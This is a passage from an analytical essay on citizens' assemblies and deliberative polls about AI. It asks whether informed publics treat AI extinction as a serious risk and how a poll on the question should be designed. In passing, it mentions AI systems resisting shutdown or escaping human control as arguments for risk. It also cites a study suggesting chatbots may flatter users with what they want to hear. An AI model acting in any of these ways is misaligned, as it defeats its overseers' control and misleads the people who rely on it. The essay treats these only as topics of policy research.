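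Goyal and colleagues also measured how much participants' order of support changed, because spread can't show whether people reconsidered or merely shifted together. If one of two randomly chosen participants supported a proposal more than the other before the 2023 forum, the typical chance that they still did afterward was about 66%. Among controls, who only answered the survey twice, it was about 69%. (These figures convert Kendall's τ, which was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls, using the formula (1 + τ) / 2.) The effect is small but consistent, with participants changing order more than controls on 41 of the 44 questions.

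Goyal and colleagues see this reshuffling as a sign that people may have engaged with the arguments instead of following the crowd. They could be right, but people who answered at random would change places even more, so the measure can't distinguish thought from confusion. Most of the reshuffling would also happen without deliberation, judging by the control group's τ of 0.385. If the answers followed a bell curve, that τ would correspond to a test-retest correlation of about 0.57, close to what Annenberg found for general questions about AI.

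In a third event, held in 2021, 617 people connected with 38 American colleges discussed climate policy and economic and political reform in 116 small groups. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to classify 6,232 of their statements as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2). In groups where the average statement was half a point more supportive, support for the proposal rose by about 0.8 points more on a scale from 0 to 10. The pattern was weaker but still clear among people who had said nothing on that topic. These silent members could have been persuaded by what they heard, gone along with the majority or changed their views because of the briefing materials, and an observational study can't separate these explanations. They filled in the final questionnaire privately, so they at least had no need to please the group.

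The link between what a group said and how its opinion moved was stronger when speakers justified their views, while new ideas made no detectable difference. This is limited evidence in favor of deliberation, because the language model scored a statement as well justified if it included examples or anecdotes. A speaker who had lost a job to software would score well, but one arguing about whether AI might cause extinction would have no past case to describe.

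## Reading a citizens' assembly on AI

Members of a citizens' assembly write their own recommendations, so they can bring up extinction even if nobody asks them about it. Yet assemblies on AI have made recommendations about jobs, privacy, schools and copyright, and apparently none about extinction. This could mean that ordinary people stop worrying about extinction once they have studied AI, or it could reflect what the organisers asked, whom the members heard, or how ideas were dropped before the final text.

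### Forty people in Lausanne

One of the fullest records comes from an assembly that EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held with the University of Geneva in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the organisers found the members:

1. They wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, inviting people to fill in a survey about AI.
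2. 734 people answered, and 177 of them were willing and able to give up four days.
3. From these volunteers the organisers drew 40 members by lottery, weighted so that the group would roughly match the population in age, sex, education and politics.

The lottery reduced the share of people with a university-level education from 49% of the volunteers to 37.5% of the members. But the organisers don't list opinions of AI among the things they balanced, so the 40 members could have been more or less worried about it than the other respondents.

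In the survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable, which is a broader concern than extinction. It ranked fourth of six concerns, behind malicious use (81%), deepfakes (77%) and loss of privacy (65%), and ahead of job losses (59%) and biased decisions (50%).

The survey also asked people to choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* gives the top three results as shares of respondents, but the others only as shares of all answers. Data protection received 36.4% of answers and 68% of respondents chose it, so about 17% of respondents (9.1 × 68 / 36.4) chose unemployment, which received 9.1% of answers.

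| Priority | Respondents who chose it | What the assembly did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting privacy and personal data | 68% | Part of one issue, on responsible practices |
| Ethical guidelines and transparency | 41% | Parts of two issues, including a label for human-made work |
| Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI | 40% | No issue or proposal of its own |
| Preventing unemployment and supporting workers | About 17% | A whole issue, with four proposals |
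| Equitable access | About 10% | Part of one issue, on access and education |

More than twice as many respondents chose uncontrolled AI as chose unemployment, but the assembly wrote four proposals on work and none on keeping powerful systems under control. A politician who inferred the public's priorities from these proposals would have been badly wrong.

EPFL announces 20 proposals but lists only 19. Each of the five issues was supposed to have two proposals for society and two for policymakers, but the last has only one for society. Some of the 19 could indirectly help address loss of control over AI. The members wanted a federal office for AI, secure funding for research and an independent body to audit whether AI meets ethical standards. A government could instruct such an office or auditor to look for dangerous abilities in new systems, but the members didn't ask for this. They wanted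 the office to uphold human rights and Swiss values, and they listed the audits under data protection and the reliability of online tools.

The other proposals have less to do with extinction risk. They include a task force against cybercrime, a tax on companies whose AI permanently destroys jobs, stronger copyright, and more money for sports clubs and theatres so that people keep meeting in person. No proposal would limit how capable an AI system may become or require that people be able to switch it off.

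### "Good servant, bad master"

The members came closest to the concern measured in the survey in the preamble to their report, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". They opposed AI making decisions in their place, so they called for limits on its "autonomous decision-making capacity" and for a relationship of control rather than dependence.

The rest of the preamble suggests that the motto is about everyday use of AI, although read alone it could be a warning about machines that escape human control. In the preamble, the members urge people to keep their human friends, protect the young from dependency and leave everyone free not to use AI. EPFL's article also takes the motto to be about systems that weaken individual choice. The bad master may be an app that someone consults before every decision, rather than a system that nobody can shut down. A strict limit on autonomy would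 still be relevant to both, because an AI that needs a person's approval before it acts has fewer opportunities to do something its owners can't undo.

The preamble also carries less weight than the proposals. It summarises remarks that members made spontaneously at the end, whereas they drafted the proposals in groups, debated them in plenary and settled disagreements by vote. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, a summary on the organisers' website, does not distinguish the two when it describes the 20 proposals as centred on privacy, transparency and "meaningful human control". No numbered proposal mentions human control. Anyone who cites the Swiss assembly in favour of controlling AI should quote the preamble and identify it as the source.

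### What the exit survey leaves open

Thirty-nine of the 40 members filled in a final questionnaire. On average they reported a more favourable view of AI than before, and the shift was statistically significant. The published results don't include a figure for concern about uncontrollable AI, so we don't know whether the four days raised or lowered that concern.

We can estimate where the members started, because all of them had answered the original survey. If they resembled the other respondents, about 25 of the 40 were very or extremely concerned. The margin of error for a random group of that size is

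1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 / 40) ≈ 0.15

or 15 points, which gives a range from 19 to 31 members. Most of them were therefore probably concerned when they arrived.

Their more favourable view of AI doesn't show that this concern faded. In Stanford's 2025 poll on AI glasses, participants became more positive about AI while their opposition to self-directed recording grew. Even if the question had been repeated, only a large change would have been detectable in a group of 39. Suppose that members who changed their minds were equally likely to do so in either direction. The chance that five of them would all move the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, and for six it is about 3%. If nobody became concerned, at least six members would therefore have had to stop being concerned for the change to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Because there was no control group, any change could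 also have been due to the news.

### Assemblies elsewhere

Three other assemblies chosen by lottery are useful comparisons. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes the US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, which political scientist Baobao Zhang ran by video with the Center for New Democratic Processes. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024) describes a national panel in Brussels in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*. *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* (Mehr Demokratie) reports the recommendations of the most recent assembly, which met in Snohomish County, Washington.

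| Assembly | Members and time | Question | Speakers | Nearest it came to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40; four days | Open: members chose the issues | An EPFL professor, a representative of the association CH++ and two members of parliament, among others | A call to limit AI's autonomous decisions |
| United States, October 2023 | 40; eight days | Risks of, and responsibility for, AI that uses health records, face images, search history or administrative data | Eight computer scientists and AI ethicists | Harm from wrong or discriminatory decisions |
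| Belgium, February–April 2024 | 60; three weekends | How AI should develop in Europe, its risks and opportunities, and priorities for the next five years | Speakers from universities, business and government | Human responsibility for AI in war |
| Snohomish County, spring 2026 | 29; about 40 hours over three weekends | How the county government should use AI | Technologists, a law professor, a city councillor and a former prime minister of Norway, among others | A rule that AI alone must not decide on people's rights or benefits |

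"High risk" in the American assembly's name refers to uses of AI that can seriously harm individuals, for example through a wrong diagnosis or a false match in face recognition. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub lists the agenda as risk assessment, accountability and the possible harms of the four uses. Members agreed that an AI system does serious harm if it violates people's human or civil rights, even when it is "technically correct". Most wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to decide who is accountable when AI causes harm. Zhang's summary doesn't mention extinction, although the members met months after the open letter that had put it in the news. They had eight days and eight experts to consider four existing technologies, which are not generally expected to cause human extinction.

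The question put to the Snohomish County assembly left even less room to discuss extinction risk. A county council can decide whether to use an algorithm to help process building permits, but it has no say over what AI companies develop. The assembly recommended pilot projects, staff training, regular checks for bias and disclosure whenever the county uses AI. One member, Jessica Rhodes, said that "humanity needs to be put before technology", which could mean anything from wanting better customer service to wanting a ban on superintelligence. None of this shows whether the 29 members think AI threatens human survival.

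### Open agendas in Belgium and Switzerland

Belgium's panel is a better test because its members had much more freedom. The organisers began with what people thought and felt about AI, let them choose the themes, and asked guest speakers to respond to the points members raised. At least one member was thinking about destruction. His poem, which the panel printed in its introduction, compares AI with TNT and the splitting of the atom.

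The members turned their discussions into nine messages, and none of the headings mentions extinction. In one message they asked for global agreements on AI, citing those on nuclear weapons and landmines as precedents. But they wanted the agreements to cover ethics, including AI in armed conflict, and AI's effect on the climate and social justice. They also worried that such agreements might slow Europe down while other powers moved ahead. They were willing to let a machine make a decision in war if humans controlled the data it used and remained responsible for the outcome.

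An open agenda can still steer people away from a topic. The Belgian organisers deliberately left out explanations of how AI works, on the grounds that citizens' expertise is "social and human, not technological". Members instead saw demonstrations of AI in 15 fields, including health care, job placement and the media. Leaving out the explanations is reasonable for a discussion of schools or jobs, but the argument that AI could cause extinction depends heavily on technical claims. One is that a system with almost any goal has reason to resist shutdown, which few people would conclude from their own experience. The reference to the next five years also steered members away from extinction. Americans in 2023 were much less likely to expect it within ten years than within 50, and presumably even fewer would expect it within five.

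In Switzerland, too, members chose the issues, but they heard from a small number of speakers. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, covered the history of AI, how it works, the data, computing power and energy it needs, open models and Swiss projects. The two members of parliament discussed digital sovereignty, regulation and data security. EPFL's account of the hearings includes no argument for or against the risk of a loss of control. The members gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, which is reassuring about the arguments they heard, but people can't easily notice when an argument is missing.

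### Why silence is hard to interpret

The Belgian panel's recommendations did not always match its members' worries. In questionnaires at the start and end, members' agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5 on a scale of 1 to 5, close to complete disagreement. Yet they devoted one of their nine messages to work, warning of lower pay, rising unemployment and less money for social security. An assembly's recommendations could also leave out a danger that its members fear a great deal.

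General worry about AI fell too, from 3.5 to 2.8, while trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8. There was no control group, and the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union warns that the figures apply only to the people who took part. The statement about worry also didn't specify a danger, so members who had stopped fearing for their jobs could have given a lower score without changing their minds about anything else.

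An assembly that doesn't mention extinction may have discussed it and set it aside. The Swiss assembly may have done something like this. By the end of the first weekend its members had eight groups of issues, which they cut to five by merging some and dropping one as a separate theme. EPFL doesn't name the one they dropped. If it was the control of powerful AI, the members chose not to treat it as a separate theme, and their silence on extinction deserves some weight. If it was something else, the subject may never have come up. EPFL could settle this by publishing the list of eight.

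Members may also have taken extinction seriously but preferred to recommend things that a government can do. The Swiss organisers asked for concrete proposals and for objectives in "operational terms". It is far easier to write a concrete proposal about a federal office or a theatre budget than about a system that doesn't exist yet and that a foreign company would build. This explanation has limits, because the members did ask for international rules on copyright. But those rules could build on existing treaties, while a proposal to control superintelligence would have almost nothing to build on.

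How much we learn from silence depends on how likely it was in any case. Suppose we start with even odds that most members take extinction seriously. Let a be the chance that they would still leave it out of their recommendations if they did, and b the chance that they would leave it out if they did not. After reading recommendations that don't mention it, the probability that they take it seriously is

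a / (a + b)

In Snohomish County, both chances were close to 100%, so silence leaves the probability at about 50%. For an open agenda such as the Swiss one, we might guess 70% and 95%, which lowers the probability to 42%. If organisers had asked the members directly what to do about extinction, the chances might be 10% and 60%, and silence would lower the probability to 14%. These inputs are guesses, but no plausible guess for the Swiss or Belgian assembly would make its silence strong evidence that informed people dismiss the risk.

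### Groups that did discuss extinction

Groups usually say something about extinction when organisers ask them about it. Project Save the World, a group concerned with global dangers, held five weekly discussions for its members from late October 2025, and Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) prints the last one. Metta Spencer, who led the session, asked whether AI posed "a serious threat to humanity". The participants agreed that it did, or at least could. Alexey Prokhorenko, an interpreter, said that even a risk of 2% or 5% would be unacceptable. Spencer later asked about warnings that machines could escape human control and perhaps cause extinction. Rose Dyson, a Canadian scholar, replied that "we should be very worried", then turned to the water and energy that data centres use.

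Spencer presents the session as a good example of how citizens' assemblies work, but acknowledges that the group was not chosen by lottery. The group's views therefore can't be taken as the public's. Fifteen people had paid to register, eight took part in the last session, and they spoke on camera in front of one another. Spencer also judged agreement partly by who was nodding.

The agenda shaped this discussion as much as it did the others. A pause in AI development is one of the main policy options, but Spencer, the chair, had left it off the list of questions because many of the people most alarmed about AI seemed to Spencer to have given up hope of one. When Spencer mentioned it anyway, Prokhorenko said a pause might be needed.

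People who choose to attend such events often agree beforehand. At the Harvard evening with Nate Soares, Kestin and Soares asked attendees whether AI existential risk should be a global priority. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 93% agreed before the event (73% strongly) and 96% agreed afterwards (85% strongly).

An event called an "assembly" may involve no lottery and little deliberation. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways for the public to influence AI, ran an "alignment assembly" with OpenAI. According to its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report*, 1,000 people took part over two weeks, and OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to the results. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) explains that participants compared pairs of statements about what they wanted to ensure when "making AI safe for the public".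 They could also add their own concerns, so they could raise extinction even if the organisers hadn't. But comparing pairs shows only which concern people rank higher, and reading statements on a screen doesn't replace questioning an expert.

In Britain, 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities and the wider public met for a day in Edinburgh in spring 2026. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls this a "stakeholder assembly". The assembly's main recommendations concerned skills, computing infrastructure, health data and a standing national citizens' assembly on AI.

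### An assembly on extinction

By late 2026, no lottery-chosen assembly seems to have taken extinction or superintelligence as its question. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), an essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, comes closest by proposing a citizens' assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. The assembly would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang argue that rival companies and countries would all gain from slowing down together, but that each fears the others will race ahead. They would therefore need a way to check one another and a witness they all trust.

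Such an assembly would also need a question its members could answer. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk a society should bear, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialised knowledge. By the same reasoning, 100 people chosen by lottery are unlikely to settle a probability on which researchers and superforecasters still differ more than a hundredfold after weeks of debate. Organisers could instead ask what the government should do if the chance of extinction this century were 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and what people should be prepared to give up in each case. Members would hear the best arguments for each figure, then answer privately before and after the discussion, with a control group answering the same questions. The organisers would publish every theme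 members raised, including those they dropped.

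## Estimating how an informed public would judge extinction risk

No deliberative poll seems to have asked a representative sample about extinction by AI. The closest substitute is the Harvard evening with Nate Soares, where the audience was self-selected and the main speaker argued for one side. But governments and researchers have asked ordinary people to study other unfamiliar and frightening technologies, usually giving them more time and sometimes using much better samples. Those cases are a rough guide to what a poll on extinction would find, though they are much more useful for deciding how to run one.

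### Two deliberations on nuclear power

Nuclear power is a useful comparison because its opponents and supporters disagree about how likely a rare disaster is, and most people can't check the engineering themselves.

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to move the country away from nuclear power. He stopped work on two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were 28.8% complete and had already cost $1.4 billion. When this caused an outcry, he agreed to let a deliberative poll guide the decision. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, describes the process:

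1. A government-appointed committee surveyed about 20,000 people, of whom 5,981 were interested in taking part.
2. The committee sorted them by sex, age and opinion of the reactors, then drew 500 at random.
3. In mid-September, 478 of them came to an orientation day. They then had about a month to study a 70-page briefing, watch 11 video lectures and put questions to experts.
4. In October, 471 spent three days together. They heard both sides, talked in groups of nine or ten and answered a final survey.

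In that survey, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to cancel them. Opinion outside the forum had hardly moved. Aju Business Daily's *Public opinion split over proposed shutdown of two nuclear reactors* reports that Gallup Korea found 37% for building and 41% against in July, and 40% for and 41% against in late September. Among people with a view, about 49% (40 / 81) wanted the reactors in September, ten points fewer than among the forum's participants. Gallup's poll is only a rough substitute for a control group, because it questioned different people and finished three weeks before the forum.

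People who arrived undecided had a large influence on the result. In *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019) count about 130 undecided participants before the three-day forum and about 13 afterwards. The final lead was about 90 people, so those who decided during the forum could have produced all of it. Isozaki (2018) suggests in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea* that they chose the practical option because the country couldn't switch to other energy sources immediately.

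Although participants favoured finishing the two reactors, 53.2% said in the same survey that they wanted the country to use less nuclear power in the long run, and only 9.7% wanted more. They also rated the importance of safety at 6.7 out of 7, higher than anything else. A politician who had seen only the safety rating might have cancelled the reactors, thinking the public wanted that.

Japan held its own deliberative poll in August 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster. The government offered three targets for nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030: zero, 15%, or 20% to 25%. The Executive Committee of the Deliberative Poll on Energy and Environmental Policy Options (2012) reports that 6,849 people answered a telephone survey and 285 came to a two-day forum in Tokyo. The forum participants answered the questions at the start, after reading the briefing, and after the forum. Support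 for the zero target rose from 32.6% to 41.1%, then to 46.7%, according to The Japan Times' *Nuclear option nixed by 50% on energy policy poll* (2012).

These percentages correspond to 93, 117 and 133 of the 285 participants, so the zero option gained 24 supporters before the forum and 16 during it. Few of these 40 seem to have come from the other options. *Support for nuke-free Japan defies government calculations* gives 16.8% for the 15% option at the start and 15.4% at the end, a loss of four people, while the highest option stayed at 13%. That leaves 107 people with no single favourite at the start and 71 at the end. As in Korea, undecided people accounted for more of the change than people who switched options.

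Korea's participants moved towards building reactors and Japan's towards having none, but they were asked very different questions. Koreans had to decide whether to abandon half-built reactors, while the Japanese were choosing a target 18 years away. In both countries, the most popular long-term choice was less nuclear power. Japan's poll was also lower in quality. Matsui (2020), in *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy*, found that its participants were far less representative than Korea's, that interested organisations had no part in it, and that Japan's government was much less committed to the process than Korea's.

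### GM crops and nanotechnology

In the summer of 2003, the British government sponsored a debate called *GM Nation?* on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Anyone could attend a meeting or return a questionnaire. About 37,000 people returned one, and most were hostile to GM. The organisers knew that these volunteers might not represent the public, so they also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue. The recruits met in ten groups, spent two weeks learning about GM and then met again. They started out less hostile than the volunteers and more willing to see benefits, but their doubts grew as they learned more.

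The volunteers therefore poorly represented how many people opposed GM, but were a better guide to how opinion would change when people studied it. The same could be true of people who campaign about AI extinction. A sample of 77 people is too small for reliable percentages, and without a control group nobody can tell how much of the change came from news about the debate itself.

The US National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008 considered a more speculative subject, the use of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and related fields to enhance human abilities. The 74 participants met in person at six sites across the country at the start and end of the month, and talked online in between. They became less confident that the benefits would exceed the risks. Like superintelligence, the technology mostly didn't exist yet, but nobody asked the participants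 about human extinction.

An experiment by the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues, published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2009, suggests that learning about a technology can move people in different directions depending on their values. They surveyed more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom knew little about nanotechnology. Among those given no further information, people with opposing values gave similar answers. Those who read two short, balanced passages on possible benefits and risks divided sharply. People who favoured free markets and were comfortable with hierarchy mostly saw benefits, while people with egalitarian and communal values mostly saw risks.

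Nobody in Kahan's experiment discussed the passages with people who disagreed, so it shows only the effect of reading them. The result is still a concern for AI, because liberals and conservatives have already diverged on extinction risk. A balanced briefing could leave the national average unchanged while pushing the two sides further apart.

### What predicts the direction

Starting knowledge seems to predict how much people change their views better than it predicts the direction of the change. Newcomers changed their views most at Harvard, and undecided people did in Korea and apparently in Japan. Kestin and Soares found no relationship between familiarity and estimates of the risk before the Harvard event. Afterwards, people who had known less gave higher estimates (correlation −0.25), so the event seems to have created the difference. The undecided Koreans, who also had the most to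 learn, moved towards accepting a risk.

Visible benefits are a better clue. Koreans who wanted the reactors often cited stable electricity, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*. Norwegians became more positive about AI when they considered specific uses in public services. British shoppers could see little benefit to themselves from GM crops. A question about the chance of extinction doesn't involve benefits, so this clue is more useful for predicting what people would want done about AI than how dangerous they would think it is.

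Trust in whoever runs the technology probably matters too. The Japanese participants met 17 months after an accident had badly damaged the reputation of their country's nuclear industry, while the Norwegians were judging software that their own welfare state would run. Most AI operators are private companies, and many Americans already expect them to use few safeguards. Participants who start with that expectation are unlikely to be reassured by a company's promise that it can keep a system under control.

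Who writes the briefing could also affect the direction, but none of these deliberations tested this by giving different people different briefings. With so few cases and so many differences between them, we can't tell how much each factor matters.

Deliberation would probably turn many "don't know" answers into opinions and increase the share of people who consider extinction a real possibility. But many high estimates might come down, because people who had said "fifty-fifty" when they had no idea would learn that the typical AI researcher gives a much lower figure and that some excellent forecasters put the risk near 0.1%. An informed public could therefore take extinction more seriously while giving it a lower average probability. Specialists who spent weeks on the subject still disagreed widely, so the public's answers would probably vary widely too.

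### Chatbots as a substitute

A cheaper way to forecast the result would be to let people discuss the question with a chatbot. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested whether such conversations change opinions in the same way as deliberative polls. They recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific and took 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, energy and chatbots from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Each person talked to one of six AI models. Three-quarters of them, chosen at random, discussed one of 12 topics for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel.

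Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues found a significant relationship for the 29 questions about American politics (p = 0.02) and the 36 about chatbots (p = 0.01). They found no such relationship among people who had talked with a chatbot about travel, so using a chatbot wasn't enough to produce it.

The relationship is weaker than it may sound. If the p-values come from ordinary correlation tests, the correlation was about 0.42 in both sets of questions. Suppose opinion shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero. The chance that a chatbot conversation and a deliberative poll would move average opinion in the same direction on a new question is then

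1/2 + arcsin(0.42) / π ≈ 0.64

or 64%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Hewitt and colleagues note that random error in both sets of results makes the link look weaker than it is, so the true figure may be higher. But the deliberative polls are an imperfect standard too. In the American part of Meta's 2023 forum, which supplied the chatbot questions, few changes remained significant after researchers subtracted the control group's.

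Chatbots also seem to be a poor guide to whether people would come to agree. Answers became slightly more spread out after the conversations but less spread out after the deliberative polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale after the polls but not after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear, which a stranger with different politics is less likely to do.

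None of the 65 proposals concerned extinction, so we don't know whether the relationship would hold for extinction risk. A chatbot would also be a questionable source on the subject, since its maker has a commercial interest in how people judge the danger of AI. The six models had similar effects on people's opinions, but they could share a bias. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, also acknowledge that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments.

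Chatbots would be most useful for preparing a deliberative poll. Organisers could have several hundred people discuss a draft briefing with different chatbots, find out which passages people misunderstood, and rewrite those passages before participants met for the weekend poll.

### What the missing poll should ask

The main question could be: "If companies and governments carry on much as they do now, what is the chance that AI will cause the death of every human being by 2100?" The opening condition matters because two people who agree about the technology may expect different laws, and so give different answers. A second version could cover the next ten years.

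The answer scale needs as much care as the question. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%". A typical sceptic in the 2023 forecasting study, who put the risk at 0.12%, would have chosen the same range as someone who put it at 4%, more than 30 times higher. A better scale would include several ranges below 5%, such as "less than 1 in 10,000" and "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100", and an "I don't have a view" option.

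But people also treat the options as a hint about which answers are reasonable, so a scale with many small numbers could push estimates down. Organisers should therefore give a random half of the sample a scale with more of its ranges above 5%. If the two halves' estimates differ greatly, the choice of scale is affecting people's answers.

Researchers should also ask how confident people are. At Harvard, the share who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28% in about an hour, and newcomers gained the most confidence. Participants may have come to understand the issue better, or a persuasive event may have made them more confident than the evidence justifies. After a balanced deliberation, some people might reasonably become less confident.

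### Briefings when experts disagree about the facts

The Korean briefing is a good starting point. The committee wrote chapters on the procedure and the science, while supporters and opponents of the reactors each wrote their own case. Half of the copies printed the two cases in reverse order. Experts checked the numbers, but nobody reviewed arguments that didn't involve numbers.

Even this arrangement caused a dispute. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017), which wanted the reactors built, complained that the other side had accepted only two of its 19 objections to their chapter. They printed five more as notes, leaving 12 claims that the society considered false. The society's side still won the vote, so the disputed claims evidently didn't decide it, but they could have in a closer contest.

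A briefing on extinction would be harder to check, because experts can verify whether a model escaped from a test environment but not whether a much more capable system would resist shutdown. Organisers could separate events from the conclusions each side draws from them. Each side would also summarise the other's case, much as participants in the 2023 forecasting study did in pairs, and revise the summary until the other side accepted it. If a factual dispute remained, the briefing would print the objection beside the claim, so that neither side could veto the other's claims.

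Organisers also have to decide how much space to give each side. Equal space may suggest that experts are evenly divided, but allocating space in proportion to expert support means deciding who counts as an expert. AI researchers, superforecasters and AI safety specialists would give very different answers about the risk. It seems fairest to give the arguments equal space and print survey results from all three groups, with response rates.

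No briefing will satisfy everyone, so a separate team should write a second one from scratch, and organisers should randomly assign each participant to read one of the two. If both shift opinion in the same direction by a similar amount, critics can't easily attribute the result to who wrote the briefing. If one raises estimates of the risk and the other lowers them, there is no single "considered opinion" for a politician to cite.

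### Separating reading from discussion

Japan's three surveys suggest that reading the briefing changed people's views more than discussion did, but they can't prove it. People read the briefing before the forum, so news in the meantime could have caused part of the change that seems to come from reading. They also knew they would soon have to discuss it with strangers, which may have made them read more carefully.

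Random assignment to five groups would solve most of these problems:

| Group | Briefing | Discussion and experts | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Yes | 500 |
| 2 | Second | Yes | 500 |
| 3 | First | No | 500 |
| 4 | Second | No | 500 |
| 5 (control group) | None | No | 500 |

Comparing groups 1 and 2 with groups 3 and 4 shows what discussion adds to reading, and comparing the readers with the control group shows the effect of reading alone. The readers should receive the same hourly pay as the other participants and take a short test on the briefing, since otherwise many might not read it.

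This design could also show whether reading increases political division and discussion reduces it. In Kahan's experiment, people with different values disagreed more after reading, while in the American deliberative polls, Democrats and Republicans disagreed less after discussion. If the same happened with AI, sending every household a leaflet would be a poor substitute for deliberation.

Before assigning volunteers to groups, organisers should sort them by their first answer about extinction, as the Koreans did with opinions of the reactors. Each group would then start with the same mix of worried, unworried and undecided people as the wider public. If people volunteered at the Korean rate, finding 2,500 volunteers would take about 8,400 interviews, and more if many failed to turn up.

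### How many people it needs

A deliberative poll questions the same people twice, so only those who change sides add uncertainty about the net change. Suppose organisers turn the main question into a yes/no item, such as whether the chance of extinction by 2100 is at least 1%, and a quarter of 500 participants switch sides. The Annenberg panel's answers implied about that much switching without any deliberation.

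If switchers were equally likely to go either way, the margin of error on the net change would be

1.96 × √(0.25 / 500) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 points. Of the 125 people who switched, at least 74 would have to move in one direction and no more than 51 in the other. Comparing the participants with a control group of the same size, with as much switching, raises the margin to

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 500) ≈ 0.062

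or 6.2 points.

A true effect exactly as large as the margin of error would be statistically significant only about half the time, because chance would push the measured effect below the threshold for significance as often as above it. An effect must be about 1.43 times the margin of error for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Comparison | People | Smallest significant change | True change detected 80% of the time |
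|---|---|---|---|
| One group before and after | 500 | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| One group and the control group | 500 in each | 6.2 points | 8.9 points |
| All who discussed and all who only read | 1,000 in each | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |

Many shifts in earlier polls would have been large enough to detect. Stanford CDDRL's *National Deliberative Poll® in South Korea Shows Wide Support for Electoral Reform* reports increases of 7, 13 and 43 points on three proposals. Support for zero nuclear power in Japan rose by 14 points overall, but by only 5.6 points during the forum. Even with 1,000 people in each group, the poll on extinction would have only about a 70% chance of detecting a shift that small.

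Discussion also makes the sample less informative than its size suggests, because people in the same small group influence one another. If the correlation between the opinion changes of two people in the same group of ten were 0.05, the variance of the estimate would be 1.45 times as large (1 + 9 × 0.05). The 4.4-point margin of error for one group of 500 would then grow to about 5.3 points. Organisers should therefore analyse the small groups as units, and recruit more people if they can afford to.

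### Asking again months later

Opinion changes measured at the end of a deliberative weekend may fade before a legislature votes. Participedia reports that anti-nuclear sentiment in Korea rose after the reactor decision, although the deliberation had favoured building. This evidence shows that opinion among people who didn't deliberate can move in a different direction from the opinions of those who did. Because it comes from a study of university students rather than the participants, it doesn't show that any participants later changed their minds.

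*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), by James Fishkin and colleagues, reports that about a year after the 2019 deliberative poll in Dallas, participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement, so it isn't direct evidence that opinions on particular policies lasted. In an experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues (*Science*, 2024), conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth, and the effect had not faded two months later. But those conversations challenged false beliefs with evidence, and extinction risk is a forecast that nobody can yet check.

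Organisers of a poll on extinction risk should therefore question all five groups again after six months and after a year. If 100 of the 500 people in a group had dropped out by then, the margin of error on that group's net change would rise from 4.4 to 4.9 points. The organisers would also need to check whether the people who dropped out had changed their views differently from those who stayed.

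Later answers from the control group would help explain what had happened. If they came to match the participants' answers, deliberation may have led participants to a view that the rest of the public reached later because of events. If the participants returned to their original answers while the control group's didn't change, the shift measured over the weekend would have been a temporary reaction.

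## Deciding what public concern authorises governments to do

Few governments would wait a year or more for a deliberative poll before legislating. Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026. Within a month, Representative Lori Trahan argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters had backed AI guardrails and that her party couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Whether she is right depends on what she wants to do, because the same evidence of public concern can justify a modest step but fall far short of justifying a drastic one.

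### Four claims that opinion might support

| Claim | Checks it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The government may regulate AI | Wording | Many people object once they hear the case against |
| The government must make AI a priority | Wording, existing opinions, stability, salience | Worried people still put other issues first |
| The government should pass this particular law | All of those, plus knowledge of the bill and its costs | Support falls when pollsters describe the costs or offer an alternative |
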